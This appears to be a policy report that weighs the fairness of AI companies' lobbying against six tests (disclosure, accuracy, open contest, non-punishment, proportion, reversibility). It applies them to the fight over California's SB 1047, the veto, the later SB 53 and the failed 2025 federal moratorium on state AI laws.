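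Equality can allow some people more say than others on a particular subject. Mark Warren, another political theorist, holds that everyone a decision may affect should have an opportunity to influence it in proportion to their stake. An AI developer that would have to pay for safety audits has a large stake in how auditors work and may deserve more say on that than the average citizen. But people who could lose their jobs or be harmed by an unsafe system also have stakes, and there are far more of them.

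The main objection to Christiano is that the duty he describes would condemn harmless decisions. Suppose the workers at a factory vote to move it to a state with a lower cost of living. The owner agrees, knowing that the town will lose jobs and tax revenue. The town's government surely wanted to keep both, but the owner hasn't tried to interfere in its decisions.

*Here, there, or delaware?* (2023), an article about companies that threaten to leave a place over its policies, offers a narrower rule based on the difference between natural and created reasons. A natural reason is an effect that the policy would have whatever the company thought of it. A created reason is a consequence that the company attaches to the policy to get its way. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of a kidnapper who tells parents they should pay because otherwise they won't get their child back, which is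 true only because the kidnapper has made it true.

One way to tell a warning from a threat is to ask whether the company would say the same thing if it supported the policy. If a new rule would make an AI product unprofitable in a state, the company should say that it would have to withdraw, and legislators should take that into account. If the company could operate profitably under the rule but threatens to cancel a data centre unless legislators drop the rule, the company itself is creating the loss. Bluffing is no better, because a bluff can still change a vote.

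The narrower rule avoids the factory problem, but it is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a company would otherwise have done. Economists and philosophers have also questioned the ideal of equality behind Christiano's argument. *Public Choice and Political Equality* argues that political inequality would remain a significant problem even if everyone had the same wealth. Freiman's *Equal Political Liberties* argues that reducing people's means of capturing political power gives them stronger motives to capture it. These are good reasons not to demand equal influence, but they are weaker as a defence of a system in which a few donors can outspend everyone else, and they don't excuse threats.

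### Political spending as speech

Defenders of political spending see it as speech, which voters can judge for themselves. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) that an official isn't corrupt merely because a supporter has influence or access, and that citizens, not the government, should decide which speakers deserve a hearing. Bradley Smith, a law professor who once chaired the FEC, has long argued that limits on political money protect incumbents, because challengers need money to become known. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that for much of campaign finance regulation, only trading money for favours should count as corruption.

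This view has the advantage that no one has to decide how much influence is too much. Any official with the power to decide that could use it against critics. Advertisements also can't force anyone to vote a certain way, and a company that spends heavily on a bad argument may still lose.

But voters can only judge what they see. They don't hear what donors say in private meetings, and they vote on a candidate rather than on the amendment a donor wanted. A voter who likes an advertisement about crime may not know that an AI investor paid for it because of a vote on AI legislation.

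The usual reply is that it is better to inform the public than to restrict speech. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, excerpted by Teaching American History, the Court called disclosure a less restrictive alternative to broader limits on speech. The Cato Institute accepts that much of the corruption in Washington is subtle, such as a deal made over drinks between two old friends, one from a regulator and one from Congress, and thinks that efforts to curb it shouldn't focus only on campaign finance law. Disclosing donors would not reveal such a deal, so the reply is more convincing for advertising than for lobbying.

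Amit Ron and Abraham Singer extend the argument to lobbying in *Everyone's Business*, a 2024 book on what companies owe to democracy. They think lobbying can help a society solve problems but becomes a form of corruption when it leaves citizens "in the dark", even if it doesn't distort the result. They want companies to consider how their actions affect democratic life and to justify those actions publicly. In a review also titled *Everyone's Business*, Néron (2025) doubts that companies can regulate themselves in this way, since their governance and incentives may protect them from democratic scrutiny. That is a reason to judge companies on evidence outsiders can check rather than on how sincerely they have reflected.

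### Six tests

This report combines these theories into six tests of whether a particular attempt at influence is fair. No court has adopted the list, and Thompson, Lessig, Christiano and the defenders of political spending would each reject parts of it.

1. Disclosure: the public can see who pays.
2. Accuracy: the people seeking influence make their factual claims honestly.
3. Open contest: opponents can answer before the decision.
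4. No punishment of participants: the tactic answers critics and does not raise the cost of speaking.
5. Proportion: the influence is not wholly detached from public support.
6. Reversibility: the result leaves later majorities able to change course.

### Disclosure and accuracy

Disclosure has the widest support, since both the *Citizens United* majority and critics of corporate lobbying rely on it. A campaign passes if an ordinary reader can trace its money to the people or companies that supplied it, early enough to take the source into account. It fails if the named donor is an organisation that hides its own donors, if the report arrives after the vote, or if a company pays an apparently independent group to repeat its arguments. US law permits each of these in some circumstances, so a campaign can comply with the law and still fail the test.

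Disclosure is hardest to justify when vulnerable people want to speak anonymously. An engineer at an AI company may want to help pay for a campaign against the company's safety practices but fear being fired. The Supreme Court left room for such cases when it upheld disclosure, noting that the group in question had shown no evidence of threats or reprisals against its members. Even Madison's remark about depending on the people alone first appeared under a pseudonym. A reasonable exception would protect people who can show they face real danger, but not a large company that merely expects bad publicity.

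The accuracy test follows from Thompson's principle that legislators should decide on the merits, which they can't do if someone has misled them. The test compares a company's claim with the text of the bill, the research the claim cites, and what the company tells its investors or staff. A company fails if it says something it knows to be false, states a guess as a fact, or keeps repeating a claim after learning that it is wrong, but not if it makes an honest mistake.

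This test is harder to apply to warnings about events that have never happened. Someone may predict that an unregulated AI system will cause a disaster, or that a new law will drive an industry abroad, and nobody can check either claim in time. If advocates had to prove every prediction, the first people to notice a real danger would have to keep quiet. Advocates can still be honest about how confident they are and what evidence they have. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent shouldn't tell a committee that it is nearly certain, and a company that privately expects to comply with a law shouldn't say that it will have to leave.

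### Open contest and punishment

Citizens can't judge between speakers unless they hear more than one of them before the decision. Useful evidence includes how long the final text was public before the vote, who testified, and whether opponents saw the claims that persuaded legislators. A company that publishes its analysis a month before a hearing easily passes this test. If it gives officials the same analysis in confidence the night before a vote, and they rely on it, nobody has a chance to point out its errors.

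Companies don't control the legislative calendar, so a rushed vote counts against a company only if it asked for the rush or knowingly took advantage of it. Emergencies are a difficult exception. For example, a developer might discover that criminals could use a flaw in widely deployed AI systems to attack hospitals, and ask for emergency powers to fix it. A month of public debate would help the attackers. The legislature could grant the powers quickly and in private, but have them expire after a few months unless it holds an open debate and renews them.

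The fourth test is whether a company's tactics make it harder or riskier for others to take part in political debate. A company may answer a critic with evidence, criticise the critic's funding, or pay for advertisements that make the opposite case, but it must not try to make the critic regret speaking, for example by pressing an employer to dismiss a researcher who testified against it. Such tactics can produce a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or advocacy because they fear the consequences. The useful evidence is who bears the burden, how well it fits the company's stated purpose, and whether the company would have acted the same way if the critic had stayed silent.

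Some justified actions also discourage people from speaking. If an advocacy group knowingly publishes a false claim that a company's product killed someone, the company may sue for defamation. The case will cost the group money and may frighten other critics. But the lawsuit passes the test if the company can point to a specific false statement and asks for a remedy that fits the harm. It begins to fail if it mostly burdens lawful criticism unrelated to the false statement.

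Legislators differ from private critics because voters have given them power and may take it back, so defeating a legislator at the polls is not a punishment in the sense of the test. A donor who thinks a senator voted wrongly on AI may pay to tell voters about it, and the voters can decide that they agree with the senator. The spending comes closer to punishment when its main purpose is to frighten other legislators and voters never get to judge the grievance behind it. Evidence of this would include a threat to spend against anyone who supports a bill, a private boast that a defeated member had served as a warning, or a campaign about crime by donors who care only about AI.

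No single piece of that evidence proves an intent to punish. Campaigns advertise on whatever subject moves voters, and any defeat can make other legislators cautious. Voters still make the final choice, so even a campaign meant as a warning is less serious than forcing a private critic out of a job.

### Proportion and reversibility

The proportion test draws on Lessig, Warren and Christiano without adopting any of their theories in full. It does not require equal influence or cap spending. Raising $50 million from 500,000 people shows that many people care about a cause, whereas raising it from five people shows only that the donors are rich. Membership numbers, the spread of donations, and polls on the actual proposal are evidence of public support. A company's sales are not, since people who buy a chatbot have not endorsed its maker's politics. A campaign would clearly fail the test if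 it got nearly all its money from a few donors, had no real membership, and won a policy that most informed voters oppose.

Defenders of the free-speech view object to this test most, and an unpopular minority that is right is a strong counterexample to it. In the 1830s two wealthy New York merchants, Arthur and Lewis Tappan, helped to fund the campaign against slavery when most white Americans disliked abolitionists. A strict rule of proportion would have counted against them. Yet without rich supporters, a minority with a correct argument may never get a hearing. Concentrated funding is therefore a reason to examine a campaign's honesty and openness more closely, but it shouldn't condemn the campaign without some other failure.

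The argument for reversibility starts from Warren's point that in a democracy people can contest and change the rules themselves. A losing side has a reason to accept defeat if it can try again. A law easily meets the reversibility test if it has an expiry date or if an ordinary majority can repeal it. Requiring reports on the law's effects also helps, because later legislators can learn whether it worked. A provision that locks a policy in, such as a long-term contract with a ruinous penalty for cancelling it, would be evidence that the law fails the test. In the United States, a law that legislators have the formal power to repeal can still be hard to repeal in practice, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

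Constitutional rights fail this test by design. For example, they stop later majorities from silencing a minority, which protects the process that lets people change other policies. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If an AI system causes a catastrophe before a legislature acts, a later majority can't undo the harm. But a strict rule may bankrupt small developers that won't come back when the legislature repeals the rule. Supporters and opponents of regulation can both appeal to reversibility, so each has to say which loss would be harder to repair and how likely it is.

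### Clear wrongs and matters of degree

In *Corruption & Purity*, Rose-Ackerman (2018) separates bribery and electoral fraud, where most people accept the boundary, from lobbying and campaign finance, which are more ambiguous. The six tests divide similarly. Knowingly lying to legislators and punishing a private critic for lawful speech are clearly wrong, even if the campaign is small or its cause is good. Deliberately hiding who paid is also clearly wrong unless the donors face a real danger. These are ethical judgements, and the law may still permit the conduct.

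Open contest, proportion and reversibility are mostly matters of degree. Two weeks of debate is better than two days, and a hundred large donors are better than one, but no number marks the point where influence becomes illegitimate. Disclosure is not always clear-cut either, because a report can be late or incomplete without any intent to conceal. Weak results on several tests can add up. If three donors fund a campaign for a law that passes overnight and is very hard to repeal, the public has had little say in the decision and will have little chance to correct it.

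### The symmetry check

Anyone who applies these tests will be tempted to go easier on their own side. The symmetry check guards against this: the person applying the tests asks whether they would judge a tactic the same way if the other side had used it. One way to do this is to describe the tactic without naming the donor or the cause, judge it, and only then fill in the names. Someone who calls a secret $10 million donation corrupt when it opposes AI safety rules, but prudent when it supports them, is judging the policy rather than the tactic.

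*Here, there, or delaware?* treats two disputes from outside AI in this even-handed way. In 2016 PayPal cancelled a planned facility in North Carolina after the legislature stopped cities from banning discrimination based on gender identity, and the state lost at least 400 jobs. In 2021 Apple threatened to abandon projects in Georgia if the state regulated its app store. The paper counts both as creating reasons, because each company attached an economic cost to a policy to change it. This classification doesn't depend on what one thinks of the laws, though many people who admired PayPal's decision would condemn Apple's threat.

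The check allows different verdicts on the two sides of a dispute when the facts differ. The sides deserve different verdicts if one spends $100 million and the other spends $5 million, or if only one of them lies. A financial stake in the result also matters, because it gives a company a motive to mislead and gives others a reason to examine its claims more closely. Advocates without such a stake may have other motives, including ideology and the need to please their donors. The check can't show whether a standard is good, because a person who excuses secret money on both sides passes it, and so does a person who condemns it on both.

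## Lobbying against California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Several of the largest AI companies opposed it. They and their allies made many of their arguments in public letters, so anyone can check their claims against the bill's text and compare their requests with the changes legislators made.

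### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

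The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut down the model and any copies the developer controlled. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they reported dangers or violations to the state.

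The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

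### Which requests the legislature met

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 to invite comments, and the state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic sent the Assembly a letter headed "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, but did not say what it would do if they made only some. Its main objection was to letting the state enforce safety standards before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones.

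The Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Did the final bill meet it? |
|---|---|
| Drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator | Yes, but some of its powers went to an existing state agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly; the attorney general could still seek court orders |
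| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove the references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of models and computing power | Yes |
| Add a cost threshold for fine-tuned models | Yes, at $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | No |
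| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had wanted. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

The table doesn't prove that Anthropic caused each change, because other opponents wanted some of the same ones. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had complained about the perjury penalty and the missing cost threshold for fine-tuning. In its August 2 letter, a16z (2024) also warned that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests. The final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests. The record shows that companies as a group won substantial changes through detailed public argument, though not all they asked for.

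### Who opposed the bill

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. It endorsed the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. CalMatters (2024) also listed Google, Meta and the start-up incubator Y Combinator among the opponents, who argued that the bill would burden start-ups and discourage companies from releasing open models. Y Combinator's open letter carried the names of more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. After the legislature voted, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto the bill.

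Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same request in August. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in a statement (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). OpenAI's letter cited Lofgren and Pelosi to support its position. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that their staff constantly discussed AI risks with academics, civil society groups, companies and venture capital firms. The letters can't show whether companies persuaded the members or helped allies who already agreed with them.

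Supporters also lobbied. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the most cited AI researchers, and Lawrence Lessig, the theorist of dependence corruption, also signed the letter.

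California makes companies that employ lobbyists report their total lobbying spending every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on. The reports don't divide the spending by bill, so they can't show what either side spent on SB 1047.

### Could developers have gone to prison?

In June 2024 Y Combinator wrote that the bill's perjury provision meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version then before the Assembly required a developer to submit, under penalty of perjury, a certification describing the critical harms its model might reasonably cause and the risk that its safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

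Wiener (2024) replied on July 1 that Y Combinator's claim was "categorically false". Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz accepted in August that this was generally correct, and described California's standard as wilfulness, which requires knowing the relevant facts. On either account, a developer who merely failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, so the claim was wrong.

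Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that executives would have had to swear to vague judgements about the future, such as how large a harm a model might "reasonably" cause. If a model later did serious damage, a prosecutor might accuse them of having known more than they wrote. Their lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less useful. Similarly, a critic told Bloomberg Law in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that perjury law is better suited to statements about the past than to forecasts about a general-purpose tool.

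The August amendments ended the dispute by replacing the criminal penalties with civil ones, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The final bill still required a senior executive to sign a yearly compliance statement, but it did not mention perjury. Y Combinator's exaggerated claim had drawn attention to a real flaw in the drafting, but the company could have made the accurate criticism instead, as others did.

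### What the polls can show

Both sides also argued about public opinion. An April 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that most Californians supported the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The poll came four months before the main amendments, when the bill still included the perjury provision and the new regulator, so it is weak evidence of what people thought of the version Newsom vetoed.

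Few respondents are likely to have read the bill, so the result of a poll from either side depends heavily on how the question describes it. Many people would favour a law that makes large companies test powerful AI for catastrophic risks, but fewer would favour one that lets state officials impose large fines on AI developers and might drive jobs away. The first description omits the bill's possible costs, and the second omits its purpose. A fairer question would state the bill's thresholds and main duties, then give each side's best argument at similar length.

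### The case against the bill

The strongest objections concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Lofgren (2024) warned that developers would stop releasing these models if they were liable for what other people did with them. Small companies would suffer most, because they build on models they couldn't afford to train themselves.

The privacy committee, which backed the bill, found a technical problem that supports this objection. The original developer remained responsible for copies of its model that others had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power in the main threshold. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI, as few as 50 to 100 examples,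 or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change how its models behaved. That is about one 65-millionth of the amount of data reportedly used to train GPT-4. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety against so much possible fine-tuning. The final bill required only reasonable care, but left courts to decide what that meant for changes a developer could neither see nor stop.

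Y Combinator argued more broadly that responsibility for misuse should rest with whoever misuses a model. Anthropic replied that a laptop manufacturer isn't liable when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because it had no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer, Anthropic argued, can train its model to refuse to help, so it should have to take reasonable steps to do so. This is a good reply for models that a company runs on its own computers, but it is weaker for open models, because users can undo the training that makes them refuse.

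Opponents also doubted that anyone knew how to carry out the bill's requirements. Lofgren pointed out that developers would have to consider federal guidance that did not yet exist, and that researchers had no standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. Supporters could answer that the bill let each company design its own tests, and Anthropic thought the requirement would push companies to develop better ones.

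The last objection was that California was the wrong government to act. OpenAI argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight House members, added that a developer in another state could release an open model that Californians would then download. They had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, so they did not oppose state regulation in general. Anthropic agreed that federal law might be better in theory but doubted Congress would act in time. Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, complained that members of a gridlocked Congress were obstructing a state that was ready to act.

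A well-informed person with no stake in the industry could have opposed the bill because of these objections, though that doesn't mean the veto was right.

### How accurate and open the campaign was

Some of the opponents' other claims fail the accuracy test. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that in practice anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill placed its safety duties on developers. It defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power, so a start-up that made small changes did not qualify.

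The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. The threshold did not apply to these models because their makers had used that much computing power to train them from scratch, not to fine-tune a covered model. None of the three belonged to a start-up, the kind of company Andreessen Horowitz said it was worried about.

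Lofgren warned that "kill switches" would destroy the businesses built on AI models, because nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. The privacy committee had explained in June that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off its customers with or without the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom in September that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". That is hard to reconcile with the bill, which by then relied largely on a standard of reasonable care.

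OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state. His answer weakens OpenAI's prediction, but Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the bill's text did not specify doing business in California. The final version's definition of a developer does not mention California either, so companies had some reason to be unsure which developers the bill covered. A more plausible fear was that companies would withhold products from California, as Meta had recently done with some models in Europe.

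Wiener also made a mistake when he told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The privacy committee's analysis, written two weeks earlier, had described powers to act against an imminent threat too. His error made the bill look milder than it was, and the symmetry check requires treating it like the other side's errors. None of the letters shows that its author knew a claim was false, but the two firms had investors' resources and access to lawyers, and should have checked their claims.

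The campaign did better on open contest, because legislators heard both sides before they voted. They debated the bill for more than six months, and the opposing letters were public early enough for supporters to answer them. Wiener said in July that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal, though he had first asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023. The critic who spoke to Bloomberg Law said that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on, and went public when the changes did not satisfy them.

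Outsiders know much less about the month between the final vote and the veto. Both sides published letters to Newsom, but neither had to publish what it told him or his staff in private.

### Was the veto a case of capture?

Carpenter and Moss would first ask for a public-interest baseline. A critic of the lobbying could argue that the bill would have reduced a small risk of enormous harm at a cost that large developers could afford. Anthropic's second letter offers some support, since Anthropic would have had to comply and thought the burden was manageable. But Lofgren's doubts about open models and immature tests are serious reasons to reject this baseline.

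If the baseline holds, the veto meets the second requirement, because it replaced a stricter policy with the looser one that most of the industry wanted. The shift is more striking because the legislature had passed the bill by about three to one in both houses. Still, California's voters also elected the governor, and a veto is an ordinary part of lawmaking.

The third requirement is that companies intended the shift and had enough influence to plausibly cause it. They clearly wanted the veto. No public document shows that they privately thought the bill would serve the public, so there is no proof that they knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest.

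It is also unclear whether the lobbying caused the veto. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection was OpenAI's main argument, and he explicitly rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He also had other reasons to be cautious. His message noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he had warned against overregulation in May, before the most intense months of the campaign. Prominent members of his own party had also asked for a veto.

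Newsom's veto message doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a politician can give one reason for a decision and act on another. But capture remains unproved, and the case for it is weakest on what the companies knew and what persuaded Newsom.

Companies' influence on the amendments is much easier to show. Bengio and his co-signers had called the bill a bare minimum a week before the legislature weakened it, so in their view the amendments moved policy in the wrong direction. But the amended bill would still have been stricter than existing law, which makes this weak capture at most. Anthropic also argued openly that its changes would make the bill more effective, and nothing in the record suggests it believed otherwise.

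### What California passed the next year

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Wiener turned their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require annual outside audits or a shutdown capability. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* describes SB 53 as less severe than SB 1047, which would also have made companies liable for harms.

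Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which resembles the core of its July 2024 proposal. Under both, companies publish their plans and tell the truth about them, but the state does not dictate the contents. OpenAI again argued for federal standards, writing to Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with those. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate the Constitution by unfairly limiting trade between states, an argument it had made against SB 1047. These arguments became more important once companies and their allies asked the federal government to override state laws altogether.

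Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models. That reason is harder to take at face value now that he has signed SB 53, which focuses on the largest companies. The removal of the liability and audit provisions, which many companies had disliked, explains his change of position better than the law's coverage does. The change may also have been innocent, since he had objected to SB 1047's "stringent standards" as well as its coverage, and it is reasonable to start with disclosure while researchers are still working out which safety measures are effective.

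The veto did not prevent California from regulating AI. Within a year, the legislature passed SB 53 and the governor signed it. But SB 53 left out the duties in SB 1047 that would have cost developers the most.

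## The push to override state AI laws

Since 2025, AI companies have sought federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. California's SB 1047 was probably a major reason, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, published in the newsletter Obsolete. The Senate rejected preemption 99 to 1 in July 2025, but the effort continued through the White House, federal agencies and new bills. Some proposals would replace state rules with a federal standard, while others would remove them without replacing them.

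### What companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", keeping it informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, participating companies would be protected from state laws on the security of advanced models. He named SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed it the year before. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

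Fortune (2025) noted that most of the leading companies had already volunteered for government testing under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for relief from binding state requirements in return for cooperation that the industry had already mostly promised.

In its response to the request for comments (2025), Google asked the federal government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state laws" on advanced models and create a single national framework focused on national security. Meta asked for preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda".

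Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sought a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development" but still lets states police harmful conduct within their borders. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, explained that the firm wanted government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. They argued that rules on development favour large companies because some start-ups have no lawyer on staff.

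The trade association TechNet went further and suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models "until national standards are adopted", as Axios (2025) reported. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic and Microsoft did not mention preemption in their own submissions.

The companies made these requests openly, in signed documents that anyone could read and answer, but their reasoning was less impressive. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta cited the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of DeepSeek. Lehane argued that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones because states would find the Chinese companies harder to police. But as Obsolete pointed out, China already regulates its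 AI companies more strictly than the United States does, and they have still been catching up.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws regulating AI. The House passed the bill by a single vote, after little public discussion of the moratorium.

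The budget bill was a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly refuse to enact and that members use to pass unrelated measures. Republicans who disliked the moratorium could not vote against it without also voting against the president's tax cuts. The bill also used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority without first needing 60 votes to advance it. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, and a ban on state AI laws seemed an obvious example.

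Senator Ted Cruz of Texas got around the Byrd rule by turning the ban into a condition on federal money. A state that wanted part of $500 million in new broadband grants would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, accepted this version, which surprised people who had worked in the Senate for decades. She then reopened the question, and the sponsors clarified the text. A state would risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme only if it took some of the new money.

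The condition put the most pressure on poorer, more rural states. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the existing programme, but the money equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. According to Obsolete, neither a factsheet from Cruz's committee nor a letter to sceptical governors from the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentioned that states could lose their share of the $42.5 billion. The omission fails the accuracy test because a governor could not make a sensible decision without that information. The senator's staff and the think tank, which does not disclose its donors, are responsible for it, and there is no evidence that an AI company wrote either document.

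Opposition grew through June. Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would void state laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes and discriminatory rent-setting software. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted the moratorium removed from the bill. In the last days before the vote, the moratorium's sponsors shortened it to five years and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the wording would fail to protect the exempted laws. Blackburn rejected the compromise. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

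### Was the contest open, and could voters have undone the result?

Whether the contest was open depends on what part companies played in using the budget bill, and it is unclear who first chose to use it. A consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the moratorium began as a coordinated effort by technology companies facing bills in several states. A lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from a16z, and said that the larger companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy. Both spoke anonymously, and their accounts are hard to reconcile.

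The evidence is better for what companies did once the moratorium was in the bill. The *Financial Times* reported that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for it. American Edge, a dark money group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium. These companies and their allies knowingly took advantage of a bill that made it hard for legislators to judge the moratorium separately.

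Still, opponents had nearly six weeks between the House and Senate votes, though only a day or two to study the five-year compromise. The Senate also eventually voted on the moratorium alone. Both parties routinely attach unrelated measures to large bills. Anyone who objects to the method here should object equally if supporters of AI regulation attach a licensing system for AI models to a defence bill.

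The moratorium does worse on reversibility. A simple majority of the Senate could have enacted it, but a repeal outside another budget bill would normally have needed 60 votes to advance. The funding condition also made it harder to reverse. The law professor Gabe Weil pointed out that in many states a governor acting alone could accept the money and bind the state for years after leaving office. The threatened loss of funding was also a created reason in the sense described earlier, because a state's AI laws don't affect what broadband costs.

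### What the defeat says about industry power

The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it, so the margin doesn't prove that the industry was weak. If all the Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans to join them, and at least five had signed a letter against it or expressed concerns. Once the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, they gained nothing by defending it on the record, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

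The moratorium also had an unusual opponent in state governments, which were being asked to give up their own powers. They have lawyers, staff and direct access to senators, whereas Stigler expected industries to win because the people a policy harms are too scattered to organise. Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general objected, so a Republican senator could oppose the moratorium without siding with Democrats. More than 140 civil society groups also opposed it. The defeat shows that an industry can lose to organised opponents, but it is little evidence of how the industry would fare on a technical provision that governors had not noticed.

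The companies' supporters had also come close to winning, getting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation through one chamber and past the parliamentarian before most of the public had heard of it. The defeat did them little harm. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress again by August. The companies could lose several times and try again, but a single win would have blocked state regulation for years.

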